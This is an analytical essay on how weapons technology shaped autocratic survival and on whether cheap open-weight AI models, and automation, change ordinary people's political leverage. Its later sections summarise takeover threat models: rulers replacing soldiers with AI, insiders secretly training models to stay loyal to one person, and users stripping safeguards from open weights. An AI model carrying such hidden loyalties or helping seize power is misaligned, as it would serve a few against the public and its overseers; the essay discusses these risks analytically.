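Since 1816, autocracies with less advanced arms have democratized about twice as often as other autocracies. Most of this gap arose before the Second World War and after 1989, and it was much smaller during the cold war. One possible reason is that the superpowers supported friendly dictators and gave weapons to rebels fighting their enemies, so a state's own arsenal was a less reliable measure of how strong the government or the rebels were.

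The type of resistance changed too. *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, notes that armed resistance was more successful during the cold war, while unarmed resistance did better on average in the 1990s and 2000s. If advanced arms matter most when the opposition is unarmed, the price of a rifle may have little to do with the result. The result would depend more on whether soldiers are able and willing to clear the streets.

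Uprisings contributed to two in three democratizations between 1820 and 2010, according to University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), so they are not the only path to democracy. The study also counts only changes from autocracy to democracy, a narrower outcome than popular leverage. It would not count it as a concession if a ruler cut taxes or released prisoners to calm a protest.

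### Advanced arms do not prevent coups

Hariri and Wingender found that advanced arms made every kind of regime change except military coups less likely. They suggest that better weapons make an army more able to seize power but also less inclined to. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to keep their officers happy by buying them "new and fancy tanks, planes, armored cars".

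The exception matters for who has leverage. A ruler who relies on a few hundred pilots and tank crews has to heed them but can ignore most of his other subjects. Modern arms may therefore concentrate soldiers' bargaining power instead of abolishing it, leaving it with a small group that can overthrow a ruler without giving anyone else a vote.

### Using other countries' weapons to find the cause

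Arms and the survival of autocracies could be linked because a secure dictator with plenty of money can buy more weapons, rather than because weapons keep dictators in power. Hariri and Wingender addressed this with an *instrument*, a variable that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. They used the adoption of weapons in other countries, giving more weight to nearby countries.

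A simplified version for one country is:

Instrument = sum of (other country's arms index ÷ its distance) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ distance)

Suppose a country's instrument is calculated from only two other countries. One is 500 kilometres away and has an index of 20, and the other is 2,000 kilometres away and has an index of 10. The instrument is then 18. If the nearer country adopts five more weapons, the instrument rises to 22, but if the farther one does instead, the instrument rises only to 19.

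The analysis first estimates how closely a country's own arms follow the instrument, then relates democratization only to the part of its arsenal that the instrument predicts. This excludes weapons the ruler acquired because he was unusually rich or secure.

Autocracies with the most modern arms are estimated to be about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in any year than those with the least advanced arms. That is a large effect, because democratization is rare in any single year. According to Scientia, the difference over ten years is 14 points.

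The method fails if other countries' weapons influence a country's politics other than through its own arsenal. A neighbour's weapons may end up with rebels, as Killicoat's rifle prices suggest. A threatening neighbour may also force a ruler to conscript more men and offer them something in return. Both would probably help the people, in which case the true effect of advanced arms could be even larger than the estimate. But a foreign threat could also give a ruler an excuse to ban the opposition, and the effect of the threat would then be wrongly attributed to the ruler's weapons.

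### What the replication found

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis with the original code and data, which cover 169 countries. They first changed the index so that older weapons counted for less. In the year 2000, a weapon adopted in 1999 had a weight of 1, and one adopted in 1900 a weight of 1/100. The estimates stayed about the same size, but the instrument predicted arms somewhat less well and some results became less statistically significant.

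The main results changed little when any one country, decade or region was left out, so the finding does not depend on, say, the Middle East or the 1990s.

Hariri and Wingender had reported that their instrument was not correlated with income, trade, wars between states or smaller military disputes, which supported their claim that it affected democratization only through arms. When Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument's values 1,000 times, chance alone produced a link as strong as the real one once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or disputes. The instrument therefore seems to be related to all four, which weakens that claim.

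However, Sen and colleagues shuffled the finished instrument because rebuilding it 1,000 times would have taken their computers about ten days. The instrument's real values change gradually over time and are similar in neighbouring countries. Shuffling may destroy these patterns and make an ordinary correlation look exceptional. They call the tests informal and acknowledge their limited computing power.

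A link with income is also less worrying than a link with war, because the main analysis accounts for income. Ingesson and colleagues' work on conscription suggests that war can change who gets the vote in ways that have little to do with how advanced a state's weapons are.

Research on a related question gives another reason for caution. *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree 2026) re-examines the well-known claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. It finds that modest changes to the statistical models altered the results, and that the instruments rested on implausible assumptions. This does not refute Hariri and Wingender, whose main estimates held up better when others varied the analysis. But researchers on both questions are trying to learn about a few rare events from countries that differ in many ways.

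It seems likely that advanced arms help autocrats survive. The size of the effect is less certain.

### Fewer soldiers for the same money

Hariri and Wingender (2024) examined rulers' need for soldiers. They found that among states with the same military budget, those with more advanced arms had fewer military personnel, and they concluded that modern arms save labour.

Suppose two states each spend $100 million a year on their armed forces, and a soldier costs $2,000 a year. The first spends everything on 50,000 soldiers. The second spends $60 million on aircraft and armour, which leaves enough for 20,000 soldiers. The second state needs to attract or conscript 30,000 fewer people, so ordinary men there gain less leverage by refusing to serve.

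In this example, buying the aircraft would reduce the number of soldiers even if the aircraft were useless, because less money would be left for soldiers. Showing that machines replace men also requires evidence that the smaller force is at least as effective. The 2025 paper provides some evidence of this from 103 wars between states, in which attackers with more advanced arms than their targets won 89 per cent of the time and those with less advanced arms won 50 per cent. The gap narrowed from 39 to 29 percentage points after allowing for differences in population, industry and military resources.

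Rising wages could explain part of the labour-saving result, since a state has more reason to buy machines when soldiers are expensive. But the finding is consistent with the work of Onorato and colleagues, who used different data and a different measure of technology.

Rulers who need fewer soldiers may also need less tax and fewer officials. *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* (Hariri 2023), the data archive for the 2024 article, reports that states which acquired advanced arms early in their development tended to have limited democracy, poor bureaucracies and more corruption. A ruler who does not plan to conscript or tax most of the population has little use for a census, and *The Perils of Modern Arms* (Hariri and Wingender) reports that these states also invested less in censuses and other statistics.

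### More destruction per dollar

Small arms best illustrate the claim that modern arms do more damage per dollar, which can sound odd because a fighter jet costs so much more than a cannon. According to the University of Copenhagen, a skilled soldier could fire a flintlock musket two or three times a minute and hit a target at most 75 metres away. If an assault rifle fires 40 aimed shots a minute, it is 16 times as fast as a musket that fires 2.5. According to Scientia's figures, it costs only 2.5 times as much, so each dollar spent on guns buys 6.4 times as many shots a minute, at a much longer range.

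The calculation covers the gun and not the cartridges, which a faster weapon uses up sooner.

It is also hard to extend to other weapons. Hariri and Wingender concede that effectiveness is "notoriously difficult" to define, and refer readers to a comparison of small arms by range and rate of fire. No similar figure shows how much more repression a government gets from a dollar spent on tanks. The best-documented gain in destruction per dollar is therefore in small arms, the one category that rebels can often buy too.

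Better rifles in rebel hands would offset some of the government's gain, but Hariri and Wingender mostly have in mind a small loyal force confronting a large unarmed crowd. The low price of rifles makes little difference if nobody in the crowd has brought one.

### Why the index cannot choose between the four variables

Hariri and Wingender connect their findings to Orwell's rule, but the index does not measure a weapon's price, how long it takes to learn, how many fighters it requires or who supplies its parts. Their study of how weapons spread uses a statistical method chosen to remove any fixed difference between weapons, including unit cost.

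A defender of each variable could explain the main result equally well:

- Protesters cannot afford tanks, but governments can.
- Protesters might capture a tank but have no trained crew for it.
- A ruler with tanks needs only a few loyal men, so it matters less if most soldiers refuse to shoot.
- The government has a supplier who will keep the tanks running, and its opponents do not.

The problem gets worse after 1945, because the index then depends mostly on heavy weapons. These are usually expensive and hard to use, need few soldiers, and come from a few suppliers, all at the same time. Orwell's example of bombing planes has the same drawback as evidence.

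The index is least informative about supply control, because an autocrat's score does not fall when his foreign patron withdraws its mechanics. Iran had fourth-generation F-14 fighters before its revolution, which earned it six of the seven points for aircraft. It kept all six after the American embargo had badly weakened its air force.

The index also covers only one side's weapons, but the effect of a government's tanks on a revolt should depend on whether the rebels have anti-tank missiles.

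### Data that would separate the four

Researchers could test the price view with the existing data set, which records each weapon separately. They could split the index into small arms and heavy weapons and see which part predicts the survival of autocracies. If price decides who can fight, better rifles should help governments much less than better tanks, since opponents can often obtain rifles too. The test would be useful but not decisive, because tanks also require more training and a steadier supply of parts.

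A full test would need a separate measure of each variable.

| Variable | What to measure | What its supporters should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price | What private buyers pay, relative to local incomes | More concessions when weapons become cheaper for private buyers but not for the government |
| Training requirement | Weeks needed to train a user or crew, and the share of civilians with that training | More concessions where many civilians are trained, even if weapons cost the same |
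| Manpower requirement | Soldiers needed for a given task, not just soldiers employed | More concessions when rulers need more soldiers, even if civilians have no weapons |
| Supply control | Each side's sources of arms, ammunition and parts, and the size of its stocks | More concessions after a government loses its only supplier, or its opponents find a second |

Some of this information exists. Pamp, Mehltretter and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Rebels’ Armament Dataset (RAD)*, recorded the arsenals of 270 rebel groups between 1989 and 2020, which would supply the missing data on governments' armed opponents. For governments, *Planes, Trains, and Armored Mobiles* identifies the range of weapons each state has held over the past half century, in far more detail than a list of 29. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Arms*, combined many sources on military spending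 and estimated the missing values, so researchers could more reliably compare states with similar budgets.

Supply is harder to measure, especially for ammunition. *The Interwar Period International Trade in Arms* (Mehrl and Thurner 2025) traces who sold small arms, ammunition and larger weapons to whom between 1920 and 1939. Such data could show how many suppliers a government had, but not how many cartridges it had in store or how many of its aircraft could fly.

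To study the leverage soldiers have when rulers need them, researchers should also look at what soldiers do. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides data on when security forces turned against the governments they served. If a ruler's need for men matters most, disloyalty should do more damage to governments that rely on many soldiers. If advanced arms protect rulers mainly by overpowering crowds, they should do so even if the number of soldiers doesn't fall, provided those soldiers stay loyal.

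The data on rebel arsenals and on disloyalty overlap only from 1989 to 2013, which is a short time to observe something as rare as democratization. The interwar trade data overlap with neither.

Even with perfect measurements, there would be too few cases. If researchers rated each of the four variables as high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations. A hundred democratizations would average about six per combination, but most would fall into a few common ones, such as the costly, complicated weapons of a modern army. Also counting smaller concessions, such as tax cuts and legal rights, would provide more cases and better match the meaning of popular leverage.

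Researchers would also need events that changed one variable without changing the others. Magesan and Swee use American inflation, which does this fairly well for the price that governments pay. An embargo imposed because of a distant dispute could isolate supply, and the sudden departure of foreign instructors might isolate training, if weapons and spare parts kept arriving. Manpower is probably the hardest to isolate, because armies usually manage with fewer soldiers by adopting a new weapon, which has its own price, training and supplier.

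## What low prices and ease of use give to users of open-weight AI models

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model for free and use it by typing an ordinary sentence. Such models pass Quigley's two tests for an "amateur" weapon, low price and ease of use, more easily than the Winchester rifle did. They are therefore a good case for asking how much leverage these two qualities bring by themselves. That leverage comes from being able to fight. With AI, fighting mostly means doing things that a government or company would rather prevent, such as searching thousands of leaked documents or finding a flaw in its software, and rarely involves violence.

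A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to produce text. Developers set the weights by *training* the model, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training takes an enormous amount of *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Each answer takes far less compute than training did, but the total grows with the number of answers.

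The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that others can run and modify the model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access to the answers. ITPro's *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament* explains that open-weight models differ from open-source ones because they lack the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can therefore change such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch, even if they could afford the compute.

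People who download a model's weights can keep them because the developer cannot take back the copies, whereas the owner of a closed model can stop supplying answers.

### The price of a given level of performance

The unit price of an open-weight model is zero, so its users pay mainly for inference. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

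Their main example is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. A campaign group with $300 could have bought 1,000 answers from the first model and about 725,000 from the second.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that they initially fell 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Mozilla's figures for an older level of performance are consistent with this. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

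The estimated fall in price also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the general fall at between fivefold and tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another. Thirteenfold is therefore best treated as a rough average.

One reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the price of an answer leaves out the cost of failed attempts, checking and the person who approves the result. Another asked how much of the fall in prices was due to AI companies selling at a loss. If investors are covering part of the cost, prices could rise again. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its charges for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla lists as the first such rise for an open model. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so its customers could look for another company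 to run the same model.

Both models in the exam example are closed, so the example shows that AI in general is getting cheaper, not that open models have a special advantage. The economist Alex Tabarrok draws this conclusion from the same research in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), arguing that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models also become cheaper to run at any given level of ability. As with rifles, a fall in price helps every buyer, and it lets those with the most compute run more copies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

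### How much skill a model demands

How much training a person needs depends on what they want to do with a model. The table gives a rough judgement for three levels of use.

| Task | What the person must be able to do | What can replace much of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model that someone else runs | Describe the task and judge the answer | The model does most of the work, but judging it remains |
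| Host a model | Choose a version that fits the machine, install it and keep it working | Ready-made apps, repackaged models and coding models |
| Adapt a model | Collect good examples, train the model further and test the result | Shared data and tools, and help from other users |

Hosting a model used to require a lot of technical knowledge, partly because the strongest models are too large for a home computer. *Quantization* makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely, but somebody has to do it and check that the result still works. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. A few experts can therefore save many people from having to learn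 these skills, much as a crossbow's lock saved its user years of practice with a bow.

Models can also supply some of the skill. A model that can write code and run commands can help a beginner install another model and interpret the error messages. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, an open model, scored 88.3 on a test of work done through typed commands, while the closed model Sol scored 88.8. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's products so profitable.

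The user still has to recognise a bad answer. Someone who cannot program can now get a working program, but may not notice that it leaks passwords. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including two leading closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Organisations find it harder to use open models dependably than to try them out. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. But only 51 per cent of those using open models had put them into production (regular service), compared with 63 per cent of those using closed models.

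Mozilla blames poor tools more than a lack of money. Its evidence is that the production rate for closed models rises from 54 per cent at small businesses to 73 per cent at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rises only from 53 to 57 per cent. However, the cost of infrastructure or compute was the most common complaint in the survey, at 27 per cent, slightly ahead of security, maintenance and deployment. Only 17 per cent said the models performed too poorly. The survey predates the summer of 2026, when Cloutier and colleagues think open models made their breakthrough in coding, so some of these difficulties may have eased since.

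### What people gain by running their own models

The best evidence about individual users comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments to learn why people chose open models and what discouraged them.

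The forum attracts casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry, some of whom sell customised models or set up local systems for businesses. People who join a technical forum probably have more skill and patience than most, so the study can show what open models make possible, but not how many people would want the same things.

Members valued control over how the model behaved and where their data went. One complained that unannounced changes to a company's model had broken their work, which cannot happen with a model stored on the user's own computer. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Members also liked being able to work offline and experiment without paying for each attempt.

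Many users wanted models that would not refuse their requests, for uses ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. Safety researchers worry about the same freedom, because people can strip out safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. The users were largely unconcerned, and argued that bad actors would exist whether or not the models were available.

Their reports disagree about cost. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to measure usage, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself.

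Both could be right, because the saving depends on how much a person uses the model. Suppose a suitable computer costs $3,800 and saves $380 for every 8 billion tokens. It would pay for itself after 80 billion tokens. Someone who used 100,000 tokens a day, about as much text as a novel, would need more than 2,000 years to use that many. People who run a model at home for ordinary use are therefore usually paying extra for privacy and control.

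Members also solved problems together. When the creator of one customised model could not afford to train larger versions, other members donated the compute and shared the results with everyone. But Lee and colleagues conclude that open models serve more as "tools for autonomy under constraint" than as a way to democratise AI.

Most of this autonomy is independence from AI companies. The therapist no longer has to trust a provider with patients' records, but has not won anything from a government. A few members did have the state in mind, and thought that companies were making AI harder to regulate by releasing weights, since enforcement would be pointless once everyone had a copy. If they are right, open weights help people evade a rule, which is different from getting rulers to grant them something.

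### The case for spreading open models widely

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues for diffusion on a much larger scale. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reads it as an attempt to discourage the American government from restricting open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and that Google and OpenAI soon joined them, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but more than 270 companies and organisations eventually did.

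The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They want AI to reach "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". They say that competition keeps the gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that customers can be confident they "will not become locked into a single provider".

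They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They also think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Many of the signatories would profit from this future, since they sell chips, cloud services or software that cheap models make more useful. Their interests do not make the argument wrong, but they help explain why the letter is mainly about the bargaining power of businesses against AI developers and contains little about the power of citizens against the state. The signatories also ask the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, which suggests that free weights alone are not enough.

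### Why closed models kept most of the revenue

Price alone does not seem to decide which models people use. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found closed models accounted for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, although they add that open models cost six times less to deploy.

These numbers match those in a working paper by Nagle and Yue, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. According to the summary Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the sixfold difference is in the prices customers pay for inference. It does not measure what an organisation would spend to deploy a model itself, including staff and machines.

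The price gap also explains closed models' share of revenue. If closed models process 80 of every 100 tokens at $6 each and open models process the other 20 at $1 each, closed models account for $480 of the $500 in revenue, or 96 per cent, which is almost exactly the figure MIT Sloan gives.

The data cover May to September 2025 and came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It handled only about 1 per cent of world spending on inference. Nagle thought its customers were unusually willing to use open models, so the closed share may have been even higher elsewhere. But OpenRouter's records cannot include people who run models on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source for their measurements because its users and selection of models were too limited.

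Usage on OpenRouter has since changed greatly. In a 2026 snapshot, open-weight models generated 69.1 per cent of the tokens, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. By August, eight of the ten most used models there were open, seven of them Chinese. For AI use as a whole, Mozilla estimated in July that open models had a smaller share, about a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue.

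Users of open-weight models benefit partly by paying less, so a small share of revenue does not mean that they gain little. But it gives developers less reason to keep releasing expensive models for free. The figures for 2025 also suggest that low prices alone do not make people switch, even when they only have to choose another name from a list.

### How far behind the best open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open model at that date. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,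 scored 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. Raschka's method also leaves out unreleased models, so the gap between open models and the best that exist is probably wider.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is also wider for some kinds of work. Barry compared models on cybersecurity for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In Mozilla's figures, the closed Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work, which means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons.

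Most people cannot run the best open model on their own computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by up to a year. The models people actually run may be further behind. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was about 20 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, so a minority of well-equipped users accounted for most of the growth in size.

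### When a weaker model is good enough

This lag matters when the user is competing against someone with a better model. Suppose a tenants' association wants to compare 10,000 pages of city contracts with the payments the city made. A year-old model may be able to do this for a few dollars, and the city cannot remove the discrepancies by buying a newer one. The association would gain an ability that once required a team of accountants. Low prices and ease of use matter most when users need to meet a certain standard, as here, and don't need to outperform anyone.

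In a contest, the opponent's model matters as much as the user's own. An activist group that uses an open model to protect its computers may still lose to an intelligence agency that has a model six months ahead and can run thousands of copies of it. Orwell likewise wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only so long as there is no answer to it.

Even the tenants' association has leverage only if the city has to respond. For that, the association may need a newspaper to publish the findings, a court to hear the case or members who will withhold their rent. None of the studies of open models measures whether users have won a lower tax, a legal right or any other concession, so the evidence for leverage is indirect.

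Someone who relies on a closed model to write programs or read contracts loses much of that ability when the company closes the account, whereas an archer kept his skill even when the king took his bow. A user who downloads an open-weight model keeps the ability for as long as they have a machine that can run it. A government that wanted to take it away could not recall the file or remove people's knowledge of how to use it, so it would have to seize or restrict the machines.

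## Whether AI removes the leverage that comes from being needed

Governments can download open-weight models too, and could use them to replace people whose cooperation they now need. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and taxpaying workers, a ruler could ignore their demands, however cheap the models were for everyone else. Andreski's argument about small armies would then apply to the whole state.

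### Why elites might stop accepting democracy

Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) gave an early version of this argument. It builds on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from a revolt. Industrialization made voters less threatening to elites because a car factory is harder to confiscate and divide than a landed estate, and its owner benefits when taxes pay for schools. It also made revolt more threatening, since crowded cities and mass armies made ordinary people more dangerous. Ordinary people could also bargain by resisting conscription.

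Garfinkel expects widespread automation to remove the leverage people get from being needed. Once machines work better and more cheaply than people, strikes and refusals to serve would no longer hurt anyone. If machines can also break up protests, elites would have less reason to fear a revolt. Elections would worry them more, because a population living on welfare payments might vote to take much more of the investors' income. Educating that population would no longer make elites richer.

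Garfinkel's argument is only partly about being needed, because machines that break up protests would also take away people's ability to fight. He therefore predicts that people will lose both the leverage of being needed and the leverage of being able to fight, as Hariri and Wingender think people did when governments acquired tanks and aircraft.

Garfinkel, who was writing about the next several centuries, also pointed out that democracy was very rare for about 5,000 years and has been common for only about 200. That record is weak evidence by itself, because some two-century trends later reversed while others continued, and Garfinkel did not count how many there were of each.

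### When the state can live on AI profits

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on money and expect the change within years or decades. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power.

The first reason disappears in stages. Companies stop hiring junior staff when AI can do the simplest office work, then replace more senior employees as it improves. Income shifts from workers to AI companies and the owners of land, energy and machines. The government then gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so it gains little by educating people or keeping them employed.

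Drago and Laine compare this with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

A government loses less revenue to a strike when less of that revenue depends on people's work. If a share h of revenue depends on workers and a fraction r of them strike, the government loses h × r of its revenue. A strike by a fifth of workers therefore costs it 18 per cent of its revenue when h is 90 per cent, but 4 per cent when h is 20 per cent.

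Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

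Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push autocrats in oil states to provide welfare, and that this happened in Oman. If they are right, Omanis won concessions because they could fight, even though their ruler had little need for their taxes. A comparison of two countries can't prove this, but this one separates the ability to fight from being needed for taxes better than most do.

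Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a ruler with advanced AI. He could detect nearly every plot, use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising, and take back any concessions once the danger had passed. AI might also replace the people whom even an oil state needs to run its army and ministries.

### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. A government that draws its soldiers from the population can't treat that population too badly, because the soldiers may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. Officials and judges also use their own judgement when they apply the law. Automation would weaken all these limits, as well as the government's dependence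 on taxes from workers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose political power to AI without anyone planning to seize it. In their account, states automate because their rivals do, because AI is cheaper than officials, and because AI systems, if the state can control them, do not build independent power bases. Companies that profit from automation spend some of that money on influencing policy, which leads to more automation. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI for advice and for writing and implementing laws. Garfinkel expects elites to keep control for at least a while, and Drago and Laine expect the same of powerful companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think even politicians could lose it.

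*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a deliberate seizure of power, which could happen much faster. People who tried to take over a country have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Suppose each helper has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 60 per cent with 10 helpers, 8 per cent with 50 and less than 1 per cent with 100. These figures are only illustrative, because real helpers influence one another, but a plotter could gain a great deal by replacing 90 of 100 helpers with machines.

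Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove the leverage that comes from being needed. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to remain loyal to that person even after an army or ministry had adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The spread of capable models would help most against exclusive access, because the group's opponents would have good models too, but it would do little to stop a leader who already commands an automated army.

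All these arguments depend on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people a state relies on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped before AI could replace soldiers and officials, governments would still need them. So far, progress shows little sign of stopping.

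### Whether votes and property would outlast usefulness

People could keep their rights even if rulers no longer needed their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. People who own shares or land would also receive income from an automated economy, as long as courts protected their property.

Democracies have a good record of survival. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) uses historical data to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States, and finds it far lower than in any democracy that has failed. *Why Democracies Survive*, a Journal of Democracy article covering 1920 to 2019, finds that weakened democracies survived more often than they broke down. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states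 that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

However, every democracy in these studies still needed large numbers of people. *Why Democracies Survive* attributes much of democracy's survival to economic development. Development may protect democracy because rich economies depend on educated workers, or because prosperous people have less reason to support a dictator. Automation would remove the first protection even as it made countries richer, but the second could last. The historical record cannot separate these explanations, because until now countries without oil have rarely become rich without educated workers.

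Norway's example suggests that votes can survive when the state depends less on taxing workers, but Norway still has human soldiers, police and judges. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but worry that they will "become less meaningful".

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems not to help with coups. An automated army might then refuse an order to fire on a parliament, as human soldiers sometimes do.

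An army run by copies of one AI model could, in one respect, protect people better than human soldiers can. A ruler who needs a thousand soldiers can look for a thousand who will obey, but if one copy of a model refuses an order, the others probably will too. But the copies may also all obey. A soldier may refuse because his own family is in the crowd, while a model refuses because of its training, so a ruler who controls the training can try to remove the refusal. Open-weight models make this easier because users can strip out their safeguards.

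A ruler who replaces his army with AI must trust it, because he no longer has enough loyal people to keep it in check. This may make some rulers hesitate, but those who went ahead would depend on the AI and its developers, not on the public.

Even AI systems that reliably refused unlawful orders would give people less leverage than their own military service did. Conscripts could demand the vote in return for fighting. An AI system that follows the law may protect people's existing rights, but it does not bargain for new ones, and it might not object if a legislature lawfully took rights away.

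### What the labour market shows so far

The arguments also fail if AI makes most people more useful instead of replacing them. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) explains that AI can replace workers but can also make them more productive, which may lead employers to want more of them. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and most firms still use AI only modestly.

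The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The main analysis ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help perform, then compared employment across occupations and age groups.

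The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, employment grew by about 4 per cent.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

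Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, which resembles the first stage that Drago and Laine predicted. But employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helps workers do their jobs, employment held steady or grew, especially for experienced staff. This supports the view that AI can still make people more useful.

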